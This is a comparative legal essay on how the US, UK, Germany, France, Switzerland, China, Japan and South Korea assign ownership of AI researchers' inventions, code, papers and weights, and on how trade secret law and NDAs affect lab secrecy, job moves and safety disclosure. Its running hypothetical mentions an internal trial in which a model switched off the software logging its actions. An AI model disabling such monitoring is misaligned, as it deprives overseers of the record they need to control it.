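# Who owns what AI researchers create, and how national rules affect lab secrecy, job moves and safety disclosure

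## What AI researchers create and which laws govern it

Employees invent machines, write software and draft papers as part of their jobs, and every legal system needs some rule about who owns the results. In some countries, the employer owns the work from the start. In others, the employee owns it first and the employer may take it over in return for payment. Elsewhere, the employment contract mostly decides who owns it. These rules assign first ownership, which is the legal right in a creation at the moment someone makes it, before any transfer.

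The rules developed around engineers, chemists and authors, and now also cover researchers at artificial intelligence (AI) companies. These researchers are few, know how to build very valuable systems, change employers often, and sometimes learn of dangers before anyone outside does. It is hard to tell whether first ownership of their work changes how they behave, because trade secret law, non-compete law and confidentiality contracts affect them at the same time.

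### One researcher

Suppose a researcher at an AI lab works out a way to train a language model with a third less computing power. She writes the code, which the lab uses to train a new model, and drafts a paper on the method. During testing, she reads the log of an internal trial in which the new model switched off the software recording its actions. Two months later she joins a rival lab.

Her training method may be a patentable invention. Her source code is the text that programmers write and computers run. The model consists of weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine the model's output. The draft is ordinary text. She also has unwritten know-how, such as which settings make a training run collapse and which ideas failed before one worked. She knows the result of the trial, which is a fact about risk. The table shows roughly how US law treats each of these.

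| What she made or knows | Patent | Copyright | Trade secret | Contract with the lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training method | Possible, if it improves the technology itself | No | Yes, while secret | Assignment clause and NDA |
| Source code | Only the method behind it | Yes, if a human wrote it | Yes, while secret | Assignment clause and NDA |
| Weights | Unlikely | Unlikely, but no court has squarely ruled | Yes, while secret | NDA |
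| Draft paper | Only the method it describes | Yes, the wording | Yes, until publication | Assignment clause and NDA |
| Know-how | Rarely | No | Specific facts yes, general skill no | NDA |
| Result of the risk trial | No | Only the wording of a report on it | Open to dispute | NDA, with legal exceptions |

### Patent and copyright

A patent lets its holder stop everyone else from using an invention, including someone who invented it independently, usually for twenty years from the application. In exchange, the applicant has to publish how the invention works.

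The researcher's training method could qualify for a patent, though not easily. US courts refuse patents on abstract ideas and often put machine learning in that category. Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), a legal guide whose US chapter comes from the law firm Sidley Austin, describes Recentive Analytics v. Fox. In that case the Federal Circuit, the US appeals court for patents, held that applying generic machine learning to a new field is not enough; the inventor has to improve the machine learning itself. The researcher's method does improve it, but according to Chambers, greater speed or efficiency alone is not enough either. Her application would therefore have to describe the specific change to the training procedure that produces the saving. The weights are less likely to qualify, because bare numbers fall outside the categories that US law allows anyone to patent.

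Copyright is the exclusive right to copy and distribute an original work of expression. It arises automatically and covers only the expression. The US statute excludes any idea, procedure, process or method of operation, however the author describes it. So copyright covers the wording of a researcher's draft and the text of her code, but a rival who reads the paper and writes new code for the same method does not infringe it. US law also requires a human author, so nobody would hold copyright in a program that an AI system wrote entirely by itself.

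Weights are the contested case. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, argue that copyright probably doesn't cover them, because an automated process sets the individual numbers, so no human writes them as a programmer writes code, and because the numbers are functional, amounting to instructions for turning an input into an output. Courts do protect object code, the ones and zeros that a machine runs, even though hardly anyone can read it. Henderson and Lemley distinguish it from weights because object code is a translation of text that a programmer composed, while weights don't translate anything. This seems right, but as of mid-2026 no US court had squarely decided the point.

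The European Union, unlike the United States, has a separate right in databases. Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models' weights protected databases?* explains that weights would qualify only if they counted as a collection of independent items that a user can access individually, and if their maker could show substantial investment. The investment is easy to show, but it is much harder to argue that one number among billions is an independent item.

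McCabe (2026) points out in *Shadow Derivatives* that companies control weights despite the gap in copyright, mainly through secrecy and contract.

### Trade secrets and employment contracts

A trade secret is information that is valuable because it is secret and that its holder takes reasonable steps to keep secret. The U.S. Code (2021) defines it broadly to include methods, formulas, programs and technical information of every type, whether or not anyone has written them down. That covers the training method, the code, the weights and much of the know-how, including knowledge of what does not work. The protection needs no application and lasts as long as the secret does. Unlike a patent, however, it gives no claim against a competitor who finds the same method independently or works it out by taking a product apart.

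Trade secret law does not protect the general skill and knowledge that an employee has learned and may lawfully use in any later job. Federal judges in California and other western states can use the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction for criminal cases, *Trade Secret—Defined*. Under it, facts that an employee memorised at work can be trade secrets, but the personal skills, talents or abilities she developed there cannot. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943* (2016) likewise gives employers no basis for stopping staff from using what they have honestly learned through their ordinary work.

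The line between a researcher's general skill and a lab's trade secrets is clear at the extremes but unclear in the middle. A researcher who has become good at spotting unstable training runs may use that ability anywhere. If the lab found an exact set of values through months of failed runs and guards them, they are probably a secret, even if she took no file and only remembers them. Judgement about data lies between these cases. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has claimed its strategies and judgements about which datasets to use, and how, as a trade secret. The research institute LawAI accepts that xAI probably has some valuable secrets of this sort, but finds their worth and legal status hard to assess while the information is undisclosed.

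Nobody can check whether an algorithm qualifies as a trade secret without examining it, and disclosing it could destroy the secret. According to *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), most companies therefore simply assert secrecy, even over information that may not qualify.

The last body of law covers employment contracts, in which three kinds of clause matter. A pre-invention assignment, signed on hiring, transfers future inventions to the employer. A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) forbids current and former employees to reveal the employer's information, and can cover information that is not a trade secret. A non-compete clause bars a former employee from working for a rival for a set time. Unlike the other two, it applies regardless of what the employee made or knows.

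The result of the risk trial fits these categories badly. Nobody invented it, and copyright does not cover facts. It could be a trade secret if the lab gains from rivals not knowing it, which depends on how much the result reveals about the lab's methods. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading labs, have sought significant control over what outside evaluators may publish, for fear that findings could reveal trade secrets. Both companies had said publicly that evaluators should have editorial independence. One person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that the facts outsiders need to judge how dangerous a model is are sometimes the same ones a lab regards as its key property, which can lead to arguments and redactions.

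### Owning, telling and leaving

Ownership rules determine who a creation belongs to. Trade secret law and NDAs govern who may tell others about it or use it elsewhere, and non-compete law governs who may leave for a rival and when.

Who owns a researcher's work does not settle whether she can change jobs or what she can disclose. Even if the lab owns everything she made, she may resign, join a rival and use her general skill there, unless a valid non-compete clause stops her. The Ninth Circuit has explicitly held that an employee is free to leave and to use the skills and non-secret information she gained. If she works under a law that makes the employee the first owner, and the lab has not taken her invention over, she owns the method. That ownership does not permit her to describe the lab's weights or training data. Nobody holds a patent or copyright in the trial result, because it is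 a fact, but her NDA may still forbid her to mention it.

The questions of ownership, disclosure and job moves overlap in places. Graves, writing in a New York University law journal, looks at American employees who write software on their own time for a future venture. Copyright law assigns such code according to what the employee was hired to do and what she intended, while assignment contracts commonly depend on whether the work relates to the employer's business, so the two tests can give the same program different owners. Graves argues that the copyright answer should prevail, because a copyright owner has the right to publish, and an employer cannot keep secret what someone else may lawfully publish. Secrecy law can also restrict job moves. Some US states have adopted the inevitable disclosure doctrine, under which a court may keep a former employee out of a job at a rival because she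 could not help using her old employer's secrets there. The European Union directive, by contrast, offers no ground for restricting employees' mobility.

### Why labs rely on secrets

For something like the researcher's training method, a lab will usually prefer secrecy to a patent. A patent application normally becomes public after eighteen months, which is a long time in AI but still soon enough for rivals to learn the method. A patent would also be hard to enforce, because a training method leaves little trace in the finished product. Written Description's *Common Questions on AI and Trade Secrecy* (2025) notes that if outsiders cannot readily discover an algorithm, its owner will probably find it very hard to detect an infringer. Patents can also take years to be granted, and Wright, in a Berkeley law journal, observes that the process often outlasts the technology's commercial life.

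A newer reason for secrecy is that trade secrets, unlike patents, do not require a human inventor. If an AI system devised the method on its own, secrecy would be the only one of these protections available to the lab.

Company practice fits this reasoning. PatentVest's *What Is OpenAI Actually Patenting?* (2026), an analysis by a company that sells patent data, found that OpenAI patents products but not model architecture, pretraining or alignment methods (techniques for making a model behave as its developers intend). The preference is not limited to AI. Mezzanotti and Simcoe's *Innovation and Appropriability*, which used data on US firms from 2008 to 2015, found that firms rated ordinary patents as less important than other forms of protection.

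A lab that relies on secrecy has to worry about what each departing employee remembers, whereas a patent holder can still sue anyone who copies the invention after an engineer leaves. This is one reason labs sue one another and their former staff. Reliance on secrecy also limits how much first ownership is likely to matter, because the best-known ownership statutes concern patentable inventions, and much of what a researcher takes to a rival is never the subject of a patent application.

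### Departures, methods and safety information

Ownership rules might affect three things: whether researchers leave, how methods spread between labs, and whether information about danger gets out.

Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reported figures from Zeki Data, a firm that tracks 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. Google DeepMind hired about twelve of them for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, and about two in the third quarter of 2026. Current and former staff attributed the departures to cash offers, low morale, frustration over Google's place in the AI race and the appeal of shares in rivals that had not yet gone public. None of these reasons concerns who owns an invention. Ownership statutes also change slowly, so such a large drop in three years probably has another cause.

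Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*, traced AI workers between firms from 2010 to 2022 and found that the top tenth of recipient firms took 73.0% of the inflow in 2022, up from 55.8% in 2010. They treat mobile workers as carriers of tacit knowledge, which is hard to write down, but their records contain jobs and dates, so the transfer of knowledge is an assumption. The assumption is plausible, since *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that NDAs and trade secret law may hold back specific information but do not stop people from taking expertise and general insights with them. The data are also harder to use for comparing countries, because Li and colleagues assign firms to markets by the location of their headquarters. A researcher in London who works for an American parent would count as part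 of the American market, whatever law governs her contract.

Methods also spread through papers, and there are signs that companies are becoming less open. At five AI conferences, the share of empirical papers with an industry author has declined since a peak between 2018 and 2021, according to *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026), which covers the years to 2024. Measures of safety disclosure are cruder. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored AI developers on what they disclose about their models, including risks, and the average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of the fall may come from a harder test, since the team had rewritten many of the criteria and added new companies in between. But some of the fall reflects less disclosure. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute in 2024 but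 not in 2025.

None of these trends isolates the effect of a law, though several kinds of evidence might. Statutes and contracts show what a researcher may do, but many people never read them, and some obey clauses that no court would enforce. Economic theory shows the direction a rule's effect should take under stated assumptions, but not its size.

Natural experiments come closest to measuring cause and effect. Researchers using a difference-in-differences design compare the change over time in a place where the law changed with the change in a place where it stayed the same. *Trade Secrets* (2018) applied this design to US states that adopted the inevitable disclosure doctrine and found that stronger protection for employers reduced innovation by individual inventors. Part of the drop came from firms keeping secret what they would otherwise have patented. This matters for AI because a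 study that counts patents will miss most of what labs do. A UK government review of trade secrecy judged the empirical evidence weak overall.

Surveys of inventors record what people say motivates them, which may differ from what would make them resign. Studies of non-compete and confidentiality clauses can measure effects on departures and pay, but most cover workers in general and few look at AI researchers. Lawsuits provide detail that no other source does, but they are a skewed sample. Graves estimates that only a small fraction of ownership disputes between employers and departing staff reach court. Documented cases of people who spoke out show how a contract can delay a warning or penalize the person who gives it. They cannot show how often this happens, because a researcher who reads her NDA and decides to keep quiet about a trial result leaves no record.

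## Who owns the work at the moment it is made

If a lab and a researcher have signed nothing about inventions, national law determines who first owns her training method. In the United Kingdom, China, France and Switzerland, the employer does, under what is called an employer-vesting rule. Germany, Japan, South Korea and the United States have an employee-vesting rule, which makes the researcher the first owner.

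Neither rule covers everything an employee thinks of. The statutes mostly deal with the service invention, a patentable invention that arises from an employee's duties or from the employer's experience or resources. Countries define service inventions differently, and for someone who does similar work at home in the evenings, the definition can matter more than which rule applies.

### Inventions that belong to the employer from the start

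Section 39 of the UK's *Patents Act 1977* gives an invention to the employer if the employee made it in her normal or specially assigned duties and an invention could reasonably be expected from that work. A researcher whose job is to find cheaper training methods easily meets this test, but an accountant at the same lab who has the same idea does not. The employer also owns inventions by staff whose duties carry a special obligation to further its interests, mainly senior managers. Any other invention belongs to the employee.

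Under section 42 of the *Patents Act 1977*, a contract term that reduces an employee's rights in her future inventions is unenforceable against her, so a British lab cannot use the hiring contract to claim an invention that section 39 leaves with her. It can still buy the invention once it exists. Bird & Bird's *United Kingdom Employee Invention Laws* (2025), a law firm's guide, treats section 39 as covering anything an employee invents, patentable or not. On that reading, section 39 also determines who owns a training method that the lab never patents. These rules apply to people who mainly work in the UK, including a researcher in London whose employer has an American parent.

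The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress (2020) last amended China's Patent Law in October 2020, and the changes took effect in June 2021. Article 6 gives the employer the right to apply for a patent on an invention that an employee made in performing her duties, or mainly by using the employer's material and technical resources. If the invention relied on the employer's resources, the two sides may agree on a different owner. The rule also covers some inventions that people make within a year of leaving, according to Bird & Bird's *China Employee Invention Laws* (2025). Long, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Intellectual Property 2026* that China has no single rule for who owns unpatented know-how, so ownership usually depends on the contract, internal rules, the employee's duties and whose resources she used.

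In France, ownership of an invention depends on its connection with the job. According to Bird & Bird's *France Employee Invention Laws* (2025), article L611-7 of the Intellectual Property Code gives the employer any invention an employee makes as part of her assigned duties. If she makes it outside those duties but with the company's tools or knowledge, she owns it, and the employer has four months to claim it at a fair price. An invention with no link to the job is entirely hers. Contracts may depart from these rules only in the employee's favour.

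Swiss law is closer to China's. Article 332 of the Swiss *Code des obligations* gives the employer any invention an employee makes at work while performing her contractual duties. By written agreement, the employer may also reserve a right to inventions she makes at work but outside those duties. If it keeps such an invention, it owes her fair special pay.

### Inventions that belong to the employee first

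Under German law, the right to an invention belongs first to the inventor and then passes to the employer in a fixed sequence of steps. Section 4 of the *Employee Inventions Act* (1957), which the German patent office (DPMA) publishes in English, defines a service invention as one that resulted from the employee's tasks or is based essentially on the experience or activities of the business. Section 5 requires the employee to report it at once, in a separate written notice that describes the technical problem, the solution, how she reached it and what her co-workers contributed. The employer then has two months to object that the report is incomplete.

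Section 6 lets the employer claim the invention by notifying her. If the employer does nothing for four months after receiving a proper report, the law treats the invention as claimed. She keeps it only if the employer expressly releases it. Section 7 then passes all property rights in a claimed invention to the employer, and any earlier deal she made that would harm the employer's rights has no effect. In return, section 9 entitles her to reasonable compensation.

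Bird & Bird's *Germany Employee Invention Laws* (2025) explains that, for inventions from before a 2009 reform, a German employer had to claim the invention in writing within four months. Under the current rule, the employee still owns the invention first, but it passes to the employer if the employer stays silent for four months after the employee reports it. The result is much closer in practice to a rule that gives the employer ownership from the start. An invention that nobody reports stays with the employee until the employer claims it, although the employee breaks the law by not reporting it.

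The German act covers only inventions that could qualify for a patent or a utility model, a simpler right with a shorter life. For other technical improvements, it provides pay if they give the employer a position similar to the one a patent would give, but it has no procedure for claiming them.

Japan lets employers decide in advance whether to own their employees' work inventions. Article 35 of the Patent Act, as translated on the government website Japanese Law Translation, covers inventions that fall within the employer's business and result from the employee's present or past duties. If no agreement or company rule deals with ownership, the employee owns the right to the patent and the employer gets a free, non-exclusive licence. If a contract or employment regulation gave such inventions to the employer in advance, the employer owns the right from the moment it arises. Under article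 35(2), advance clauses that claim any other invention are void.

Since 1 April 2016, when a 2015 amendment took effect, Japanese employers have been able to own employee inventions from the outset. Before then, a company could only take the right over from the employee, and Managing IP's *Japan* gives the resulting uncertainty about title as one reason for the change. The legislature made employer ownership optional because some smaller companies and universities wanted to leave inventions with their staff. *Employee Invention System in Japan* (Murata and Kusafuka, 2024) advises employers to adopt written rules, because a company with only a licence cannot stop the employee from selling the right to someone else.

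South Korea has moved in the same direction. Its Invention Promotion Act used to require an employer that wanted an employee's invention to tell her so within four months of her reporting it, according to Managing IP's *Korea’s updated employee invention system*. Since 7 August 2024, companies whose rules transfer employees' inventions to them have not had to give this notice. The law firm Shin & Kim explains that the right to an invention then passes to the company as soon as the employee completes it.

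### Assignment in the United States

The United States has no general statute on employees' inventions, so the basic rule of patent law applies, and the inventor owns the invention. The main modern authority is the U.S. Supreme Court's 2011 decision in *Board of Trustees of the Leland Stanford Junior University v. Roche Molecular* (*Stanford v. Roche*).

Mark Holodniy joined Stanford around 1988 as a research fellow and signed a form in which he "agree[d] to assign" his inventions to the university. His supervisor sent him to Cetus, a small company, to learn a technique for copying DNA. Cetus first made him sign a visitor's form, under which he "do[es] hereby assign" to Cetus whatever he invented as a result of his access. Over nine months there, he worked out a way to measure the amount of HIV in a patient's blood. Stanford later obtained three patents on the method. Roche bought the relevant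 part of Cetus's business and sold test kits that used the method. Stanford sued Roche in 2005.

The Federal Circuit held that Holodniy had only promised to transfer his rights to Stanford in the future, while the Cetus form transferred them immediately. Cetus's rights, and therefore Roche's, came first. Stanford argued that the Bayh-Dole Act, a 1980 statute on federally funded inventions, gave it title automatically because federal money had paid for some of the work. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed, holding that the act lets a university keep title it already has and that employing an inventor is not enough to acquire title.

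The Supreme Court did not review the distinction between "agree to assign" and "hereby assign", which remains a Federal Circuit rule. Justice Breyer, in dissent, doubted the precedent behind it, and Justice Sotomayor, who voted with the majority, shared his concerns. American employers still have good reason to follow the rule. Goodwin Procter's *Patents, Employment Contracts And Automatic Assignment* (2008) describes how it worked in DDB Technologies v. MLB Advanced Media. While working at Schlumberger, David Barstow invented a method for simulating live events, such as sports matches, on a computer. He then co-founded DDB and transferred his rights to it. DDB sued the media arm of Major League Baseball for infringement. During the case, the defendant bought whatever rights Schlumberger had in the patents and argued that it was now an owner.

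In his contract with Schlumberger, Barstow "agrees to and does hereby grant and assign" inventions connected with the company's business. The Federal Circuit held that federal law decides whether such a clause transfers title automatically, and that this one did so the moment an invention came into being. But state law decides whether the clause covers a particular invention, so the court sent the case back for more evidence. In 2009 the trial judge ruled that DDB owned the patents despite the old contract (McKenzie, 2009, *DDB Owns Rights To Patents In MLB Spat*). Careful drafting can therefore settle when title passes, but the parties may still spend years arguing about whether the clause covered the invention.

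An American employer without a written assignment clause may still have some rights to an employee's invention, though a careful lab would not rely on them. Courts can order a person hired to solve a particular problem to assign the solution to the employer. They can also give an employer whose resources went into an invention a "shop right", a licence to use it without paying.

Under California's *Labor Code section 2870*, as published by Public.Law, an assignment clause cannot cover an invention that an employee developed entirely on her own time and without the employer's equipment, supplies, facilities or trade secrets. The clause can still cover the invention if it resulted from work she did for the employer, or if it relates to the employer's business or to research that the employer is doing or demonstrably expects to do. The second exception is very wide for an AI lab that sells general-purpose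 models and studies many uses for them. A researcher's weekend tool for reading medical scans might relate to her lab's business even if nobody there had worked on one.

Under *Labor Code section 2872* (Public.Law), the employer must give the employee written notice of these limits when she signs, and she must prove that the invention qualifies. Washington and New York have similar laws, while many other states leave the question to contracts.

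### Code and papers

Several of these countries treat software differently from other writing under copyright law. Employers own or control the software almost everywhere. In the European Union, Directive 2009/24/EC gives employers the exclusive right to exercise all economic rights in programs that employees write in their jobs, unless a contract provides otherwise. Germany implements this rule in section 69b of its Copyright Act. In France, according to CMS's *Le salarié créateur de logiciel*, rights in software go to the employer automatically and without extra pay.

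Switzerland, although outside the EU, has nearly the same rule. Article 17 of the *Federal Act on Copyright and Related Rights* (1992), as published on the legal website Lawbrary, entitles only the employer to exercise the rights of use. Chambers' *Trade Marks & Copyright 2025* (2025) treats this as a presumption that the employee, who remains the author, has granted a broad licence. In all these countries, the programmer may still be the author in name while the company decides who can copy and sell the program.

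France and Germany have no equivalent rule for ordinary text such as research papers, so the employee is the author and the lab's rights depend on what her contract transfers, expressly or by implication. The US work-made-for-hire rule, by contrast, treats the employer as the author of anything an employee writes within the scope of her job, including code and papers. British law similarly makes the employer the first owner of copyright in employees' written work, unless they have agreed otherwise.

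Japan's rule falls between these. Murata and Kusafuka explain that article 15 of its Copyright Act makes the employer the author of work that an employee creates in the course of duty and on the employer's initiative, if the employer publishes it under its own name. The name requirement does not apply to programs. South Korean law is similar. In China, the employer usually owns the software an employee writes. The employee normally keeps the copyright in a paper, but the employer has priority in using it within its business.

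| Country | Invention made in the job | Code written in the job | Paper written in the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Employee first; passes to the employer unless it releases the invention within four months of a proper report | Employee is the author; employer alone may exploit it | Employee, subject to the contract |
| Japan | Employee first, unless a company rule gives it to the employer from the outset | Employer | Employer, if it appears under the employer's name |
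| South Korea | Employee; passes on completion if company rules provide for it | Employer | Employer, if it appears under the employer's name |
| United States | Employee, until a written assignment takes effect | Employer | Employer |
| United Kingdom | Employer | Employer | Employer |
| China | Employer | Employer, in most cases | Usually the employee; employer has priority in using it |
| France | Employer, if within assigned duties | Employer | Employee, subject to the contract |
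| Switzerland | Employer | Employee is the author; employer alone may exploit it | Employee, subject to the contract |

The table has no column for model weights or the result of the risk trial because none of these laws specifically assigns ownership of either.

### The same researcher in five places

Suppose the researcher works in Germany, her training method could qualify for a patent there, and she reports it to the lab on the day she reads the log of the risk trial. Two months later she leaves for the rival. If the lab has not yet responded, she still owns the invention on her first day in the new job. But her departure does not affect either side's rights under the Employee Inventions Act, so the lab can claim the method at any point in the next two months. If it does nothing, the law will then treat it as having claimed the method. If she has sold the method to the rival in the meantime,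 the sale has no effect to the extent that it harms the lab. Once the lab has claimed the method, she has only a right to compensation for it. The lab controls the code from the start, and she is the author of the draft paper.

In California, the result depends on her contract. With a "hereby assign" clause, the lab owns the method as soon as she invents it. If it only promises a future assignment, she holds legal title until she signs another document. The rival's contract might then contain a present assignment broad enough to cover the method, and the two companies would have to argue over whose claim prevails. The lab is the legal author of her code and paper because she wrote them as part of her job.

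Section 39 gives the British lab the invention without any assignment clause, because she was employed to improve training and an improved training method is an expected result of that work. The lab is also the first owner of copyright in the code and the paper. A clause assigning all her future inventions would not strengthen the lab's claim here, and section 42 would make it unenforceable to the extent that it went further than section 39.

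In China, the lab has the right to apply for the patent because the researcher made the invention as part of her duties. The lab will usually own the code too. She would normally hold copyright in the paper, but that does not allow her to publish the lab's secrets in it.

If the Japanese lab's employment regulations cover inventions, the lab owns the method from the outset. If they don't, the researcher owns it, the lab has only a licence to use it, and the rival could buy the patent right from her. Either way, the lab is the author of her code. Her paper probably belongs to her if it is published under her own name, as AI papers usually are, and to the lab if it is published as a company report with the company as author.

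### What remains different after the transfer

In all five places, a well-organised lab ends up with the training method and control of the code, so the two families of rules do converge on this narrow point. The U.S. Supreme Court similarly noted in Stanford v. Roche that, once universities obtain effective assignments, the Bayh-Dole Act works in practice much as Stanford had wanted. The reforms in Germany, Japan and South Korea have narrowed the gap further by removing steps at which an employer could lose an invention by failing to act.

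The phrase "well-organised" matters because a rule that makes the employee the first owner leaves room for mistakes in the paperwork. Stanford lost its case against Roche through such a mistake. Small start-ups are more likely to make them than large labs with legal departments. Even when the transfer works, the employee's position differs between countries in four ways.

Pay is the most visible difference, but it does not depend on whether the employer or the inventor owns an invention first. France and China give first ownership to the employer but still require inventor remuneration, a payment on top of salary when an employer takes over an employee's invention. The United States gives first ownership to the inventor, but no general statute requires private employers to pay her anything extra. Germany and Japan require compensation or other benefits, while a UK court may award them only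 in exceptional cases. Comparing countries by first ownership alone therefore confuses the effects of ownership with the effects of pay.

The trigger for payment is just as important for AI labs, which patent little of their core work. According to Bird & Bird, a British employee can claim only if a patent has been granted. Article 15 of China's Patent Law also ties the reward to the grant of a patent, although a separate Chinese law on technical achievements may cover some secrets. In Germany, the right to compensation arises when the employer claims the invention, and in France it arises whether or not the employer files for a patent. A lab that keeps a patentable training method secret may therefore owe its inventor money in Germany or France but nothing under the UK patent statute.

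Countries also differ on whether researchers must report their inventions. A German researcher has to write a report that names her co-workers and describes what each contributed, and a French one has to submit a disclosure and propose which class the invention belongs to. These documents create a dated record of who invented what, which can help both sides in a later dispute. An American lab has such a record only if it requires one in the contract. Goodwin Procter recommends that employers do so, because disputes about the scope of an assignment clause tend to depend on the facts.

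Countries differ in how far a contract can change these rules. Section 22 of the German Employee Inventions Act bars agreements that leave the employee worse off unless they are made after she has reported the invention. France allows only terms that favour the employee. In the UK and Japan, a hiring contract cannot give the employer inventions that the statute leaves with the employee. American labs have much more freedom. In states without a law like California's, a contract can cover nearly everything a researcher invents while she works at the lab, although courts sometimes refuse to enforce the most extreme clauses.

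These limits matter most for work done in one's own time. Suppose the researcher's job is to make training very large models cheaper. On weekends, she uses her own laptop and published papers to work on a method for shrinking language models to run on a phone.

- In California, the lab's assignment clause can probably reach the method, because it relates to the lab's business. Having used her own time and laptop does not help her.
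- A British court would ask what her normal duties were. If they did not extend to small models, the method is hers, and no clause in her hiring contract can change that.
- German law is less interested in whether she worked at a weekend than in whether the method rests essentially on the lab's experience. If it does, the lab may take it and must pay. If not, she owns it, but has to tell the lab about it and, before exploiting it while still employed there, offer the lab at least a non-exclusive licence on reasonable terms if the method falls within its field.
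- In Japan, it is not enough that the method falls within the lab's business. It must also result from her duties, though Murata and Kusafuka note that research an employee takes up voluntarily can count. If it falls outside her duties, the lab cannot claim it in advance.
- Under the Chinese rule, she keeps the method unless it formed part of her duties or she relied mainly on the lab's resources.

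On these facts the researcher is better protected in the UK, even though initial ownership goes to the employer there and to the employee in California. For a researcher who plans to leave and start a company based on a weekend project, the scope of the employer's claim is likely to matter far more than who owned her ordinary work for the first four months.

### Work that AI systems do

All these rules assume that a person made the work. Suppose instead that the researcher gave an AI agent a goal and returned a week later to find the training method and the code finished. The employer-vesting and employee-vesting rules both require an invention made by an employee, and it is doubtful that this would count as one.

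Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist, brought the patent half of this problem before the courts by naming his AI system as the inventor in applications around the world. The US Federal Circuit held in 2022 that an inventor must be a human being, and the UK Supreme Court reached the same result in 2023. The UK court also rejected Thaler's argument that he was entitled to the invention because he owned the machine, which weakens a lab's claim to its AI system's inventions if the claim rests only on owning the system.

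A human who uses AI can still be an inventor. Germany's Federal Court of Justice held in 2024 that only a person can be named as inventor, but allowed an application in which Thaler named himself and stated that he had prompted the AI system to produce the invention. The US patent office treats AI systems as tools and asks whether a human conceived the invention, meaning that she had a definite idea of the complete, working invention in mind. Someone who specifies a change to the training procedure and uses an agent to test it should qualify, while someone who asks for a cheaper method and accepts whatever comes back probably should not. Many projects will fall in between, and it will often be hard to establish afterwards whether the decisive idea came from a person or the AI system.

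Inventor compensation gives the lab and the employee different interests in who counts as the inventor. A lab that wants a patent needs to name a human, and in Germany naming an employee as the inventor supports her claim to compensation. The lab could then argue for a smaller sum, because the statute takes the company's contribution into account and the company supplied the AI system. A lab that prefers secrecy does not need to name anyone and has some reason not to. The employee would then have to rely on records that the lab holds to show that she made a patentable invention herself.

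Copyright raises the same difficulty for code. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. confirmed the US requirement of a human author in 2025, in another case that Thaler brought. He argued that the law already treats a company as the author when a work is made for hire. The court answered that an employer can be considered the author of what people create for it, but that this does not make a machine an author. Chambers reports that Swiss law also requires a human author. A lab can therefore own the parts of a program that its staff wrote or creatively arranged, but not necessarily the rest.

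Other countries are less strict. When a computer generates a work without a human author, British law treats the person who arranged for its creation as the author, though the government has consulted on removing this rule. If an employee makes those arrangements as part of her job, her employer would presumably own the result. In 2023 a Beijing court ruled that a man who had written and refined detailed prompts was the author of the picture an AI system produced from them. Similar reasoning might extend copyright to AI-generated code if the person asking for it made enough of the creative choices.

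Using the lab's AI systems could also weaken a researcher's claim to her own projects. If she does weekend work with an internal model, she has probably used the employer's equipment, in which case California's protection no longer applies, whether or not the project relates to the lab's business. Under China's test, she may have relied mainly on the employer's technical resources, which would also weaken her claim. Using a public chatbot that she pays for herself should not count against her under either test.

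If work has no inventor or author, an assignment clause has no patent right or copyright to transfer, so the lab has to rely on secrecy. The researcher keeps any general skill she gained from watching the agent work, but she would have no claim to payment as an inventor, even in Germany.

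## What ownership statutes require about secrecy and leaving

Employers usually protect secrets through trade secret law and confidentiality contracts. In Germany and China, the law on employees' inventions also gives them some protection, even if a researcher has signed nothing. The German Employee Inventions Act requires researchers to keep certain inventions secret, including after they resign. Chinese law can give a former employer ownership of an invention that a researcher makes in her next job.

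### The German duty of secrecy

Section 5 of the German act requires a researcher to report a service invention to the lab as soon as she makes it. The report must describe the invention, the instructions she received and the company experience she drew on. She must also attach any notes needed to understand the invention. The lab then has a detailed account of the method, which would make it hard for her to claim later that she worked it out at her next job.

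Section 24 of Germany's Employee Inventions Act, in the DPMA translation, requires a researcher to keep a service invention secret until it becomes free, which happens only if the lab releases it in writing. The lab must also keep the invention secret for as long as her legitimate interests require. Patent offices grant patents only for new inventions, so if the lab published the method and then released it to her, she would probably have nothing left to patent. Other people who learn of the invention through the act's procedures may neither use nor publish it.

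Section 26 preserves both sides' rights and duties after the job ends, so a researcher who joins a rival two months after reporting her training method must still keep it secret, whether or not she signed an NDA. The act sets no time limit on this duty. Once the patent office publishes an application for the method, there is nothing left to keep secret, but if the lab never files, her duty could last for many years. Section 25 also leaves her other duties as an employee in place, so a confidentiality clause can apply in addition to the statute.

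### The German duty to file for a patent

Section 13 seems to work against secrecy. It requires the employer to apply without delay for a German patent on any service invention an employee reports, or for a utility model if that suits the invention better, and filing would eventually make the method public. An American lab that owns an invention has no such duty. If a German lab claims an invention but doesn't file, the employee can set a reasonable deadline, after which she may file in the lab's name and at its expense. Since section 26 preserves her rights, she could apparently do this even after moving to a rival.

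A lab that wants to keep the method secret can ask the researcher to agree that it need not file a patent application. It can ask only after she has reported the invention, because section 22 bars advance agreements that leave her worse off. She can challenge manifestly unfair terms until six months after she leaves the lab.

Under Section 17, the lab can also decide without her consent not to file, if the legitimate interests of the business require secrecy and the lab acknowledges to her that the invention qualifies for protection. If the lab doubts that the invention qualifies, it can ask the Arbitration Board, a patent office panel that handles disputes between employers and inventors, to seek an agreement on whether it does. Such doubts could be common with AI methods.

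The lab must then pay compensation that takes account of what the employee loses because there is no patent. Without a patent, for example, the lab cannot stop a rival that finds the method independently, so the invention may earn less. A lab that has acknowledged that an invention is patentable can also hardly argue later that it owes the employee little because it was not.

These rules probably push firms towards publication, but only weakly. A German lab that wants to keep an invention secret has to justify the secrecy, make a concession to the inventor and perhaps pay her more. But a training method is a strong candidate for secrecy under section 17, because a patent would reveal it to rivals. Dehns, a firm of patent attorneys, presents secrecy as an ordinary option for a German employer that does not want to disclose its know-how. The duty to file may therefore have more effect on minor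 inventions, whose publication helps rivals least. Measuring the effect would require companies' internal records of the inventions they chose not to file.

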